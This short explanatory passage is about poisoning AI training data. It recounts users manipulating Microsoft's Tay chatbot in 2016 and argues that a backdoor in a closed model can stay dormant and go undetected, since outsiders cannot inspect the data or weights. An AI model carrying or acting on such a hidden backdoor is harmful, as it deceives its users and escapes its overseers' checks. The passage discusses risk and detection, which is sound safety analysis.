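There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning the training data of a deployed frontier model. The closest well-known event involved a much simpler system, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day of its launch in March 2016 after users organised to make it post abuse. Many of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to, so the abuse was only partly a result of what Tay had learned.

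The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for server break-ins. A backdoor can go unused for as long as a model is in service, leaving no victim to report it. Outsiders also have little chance of finding one in a closed model, because its developer publishes neither the training data nor the weights that a method like Khilar's needs.
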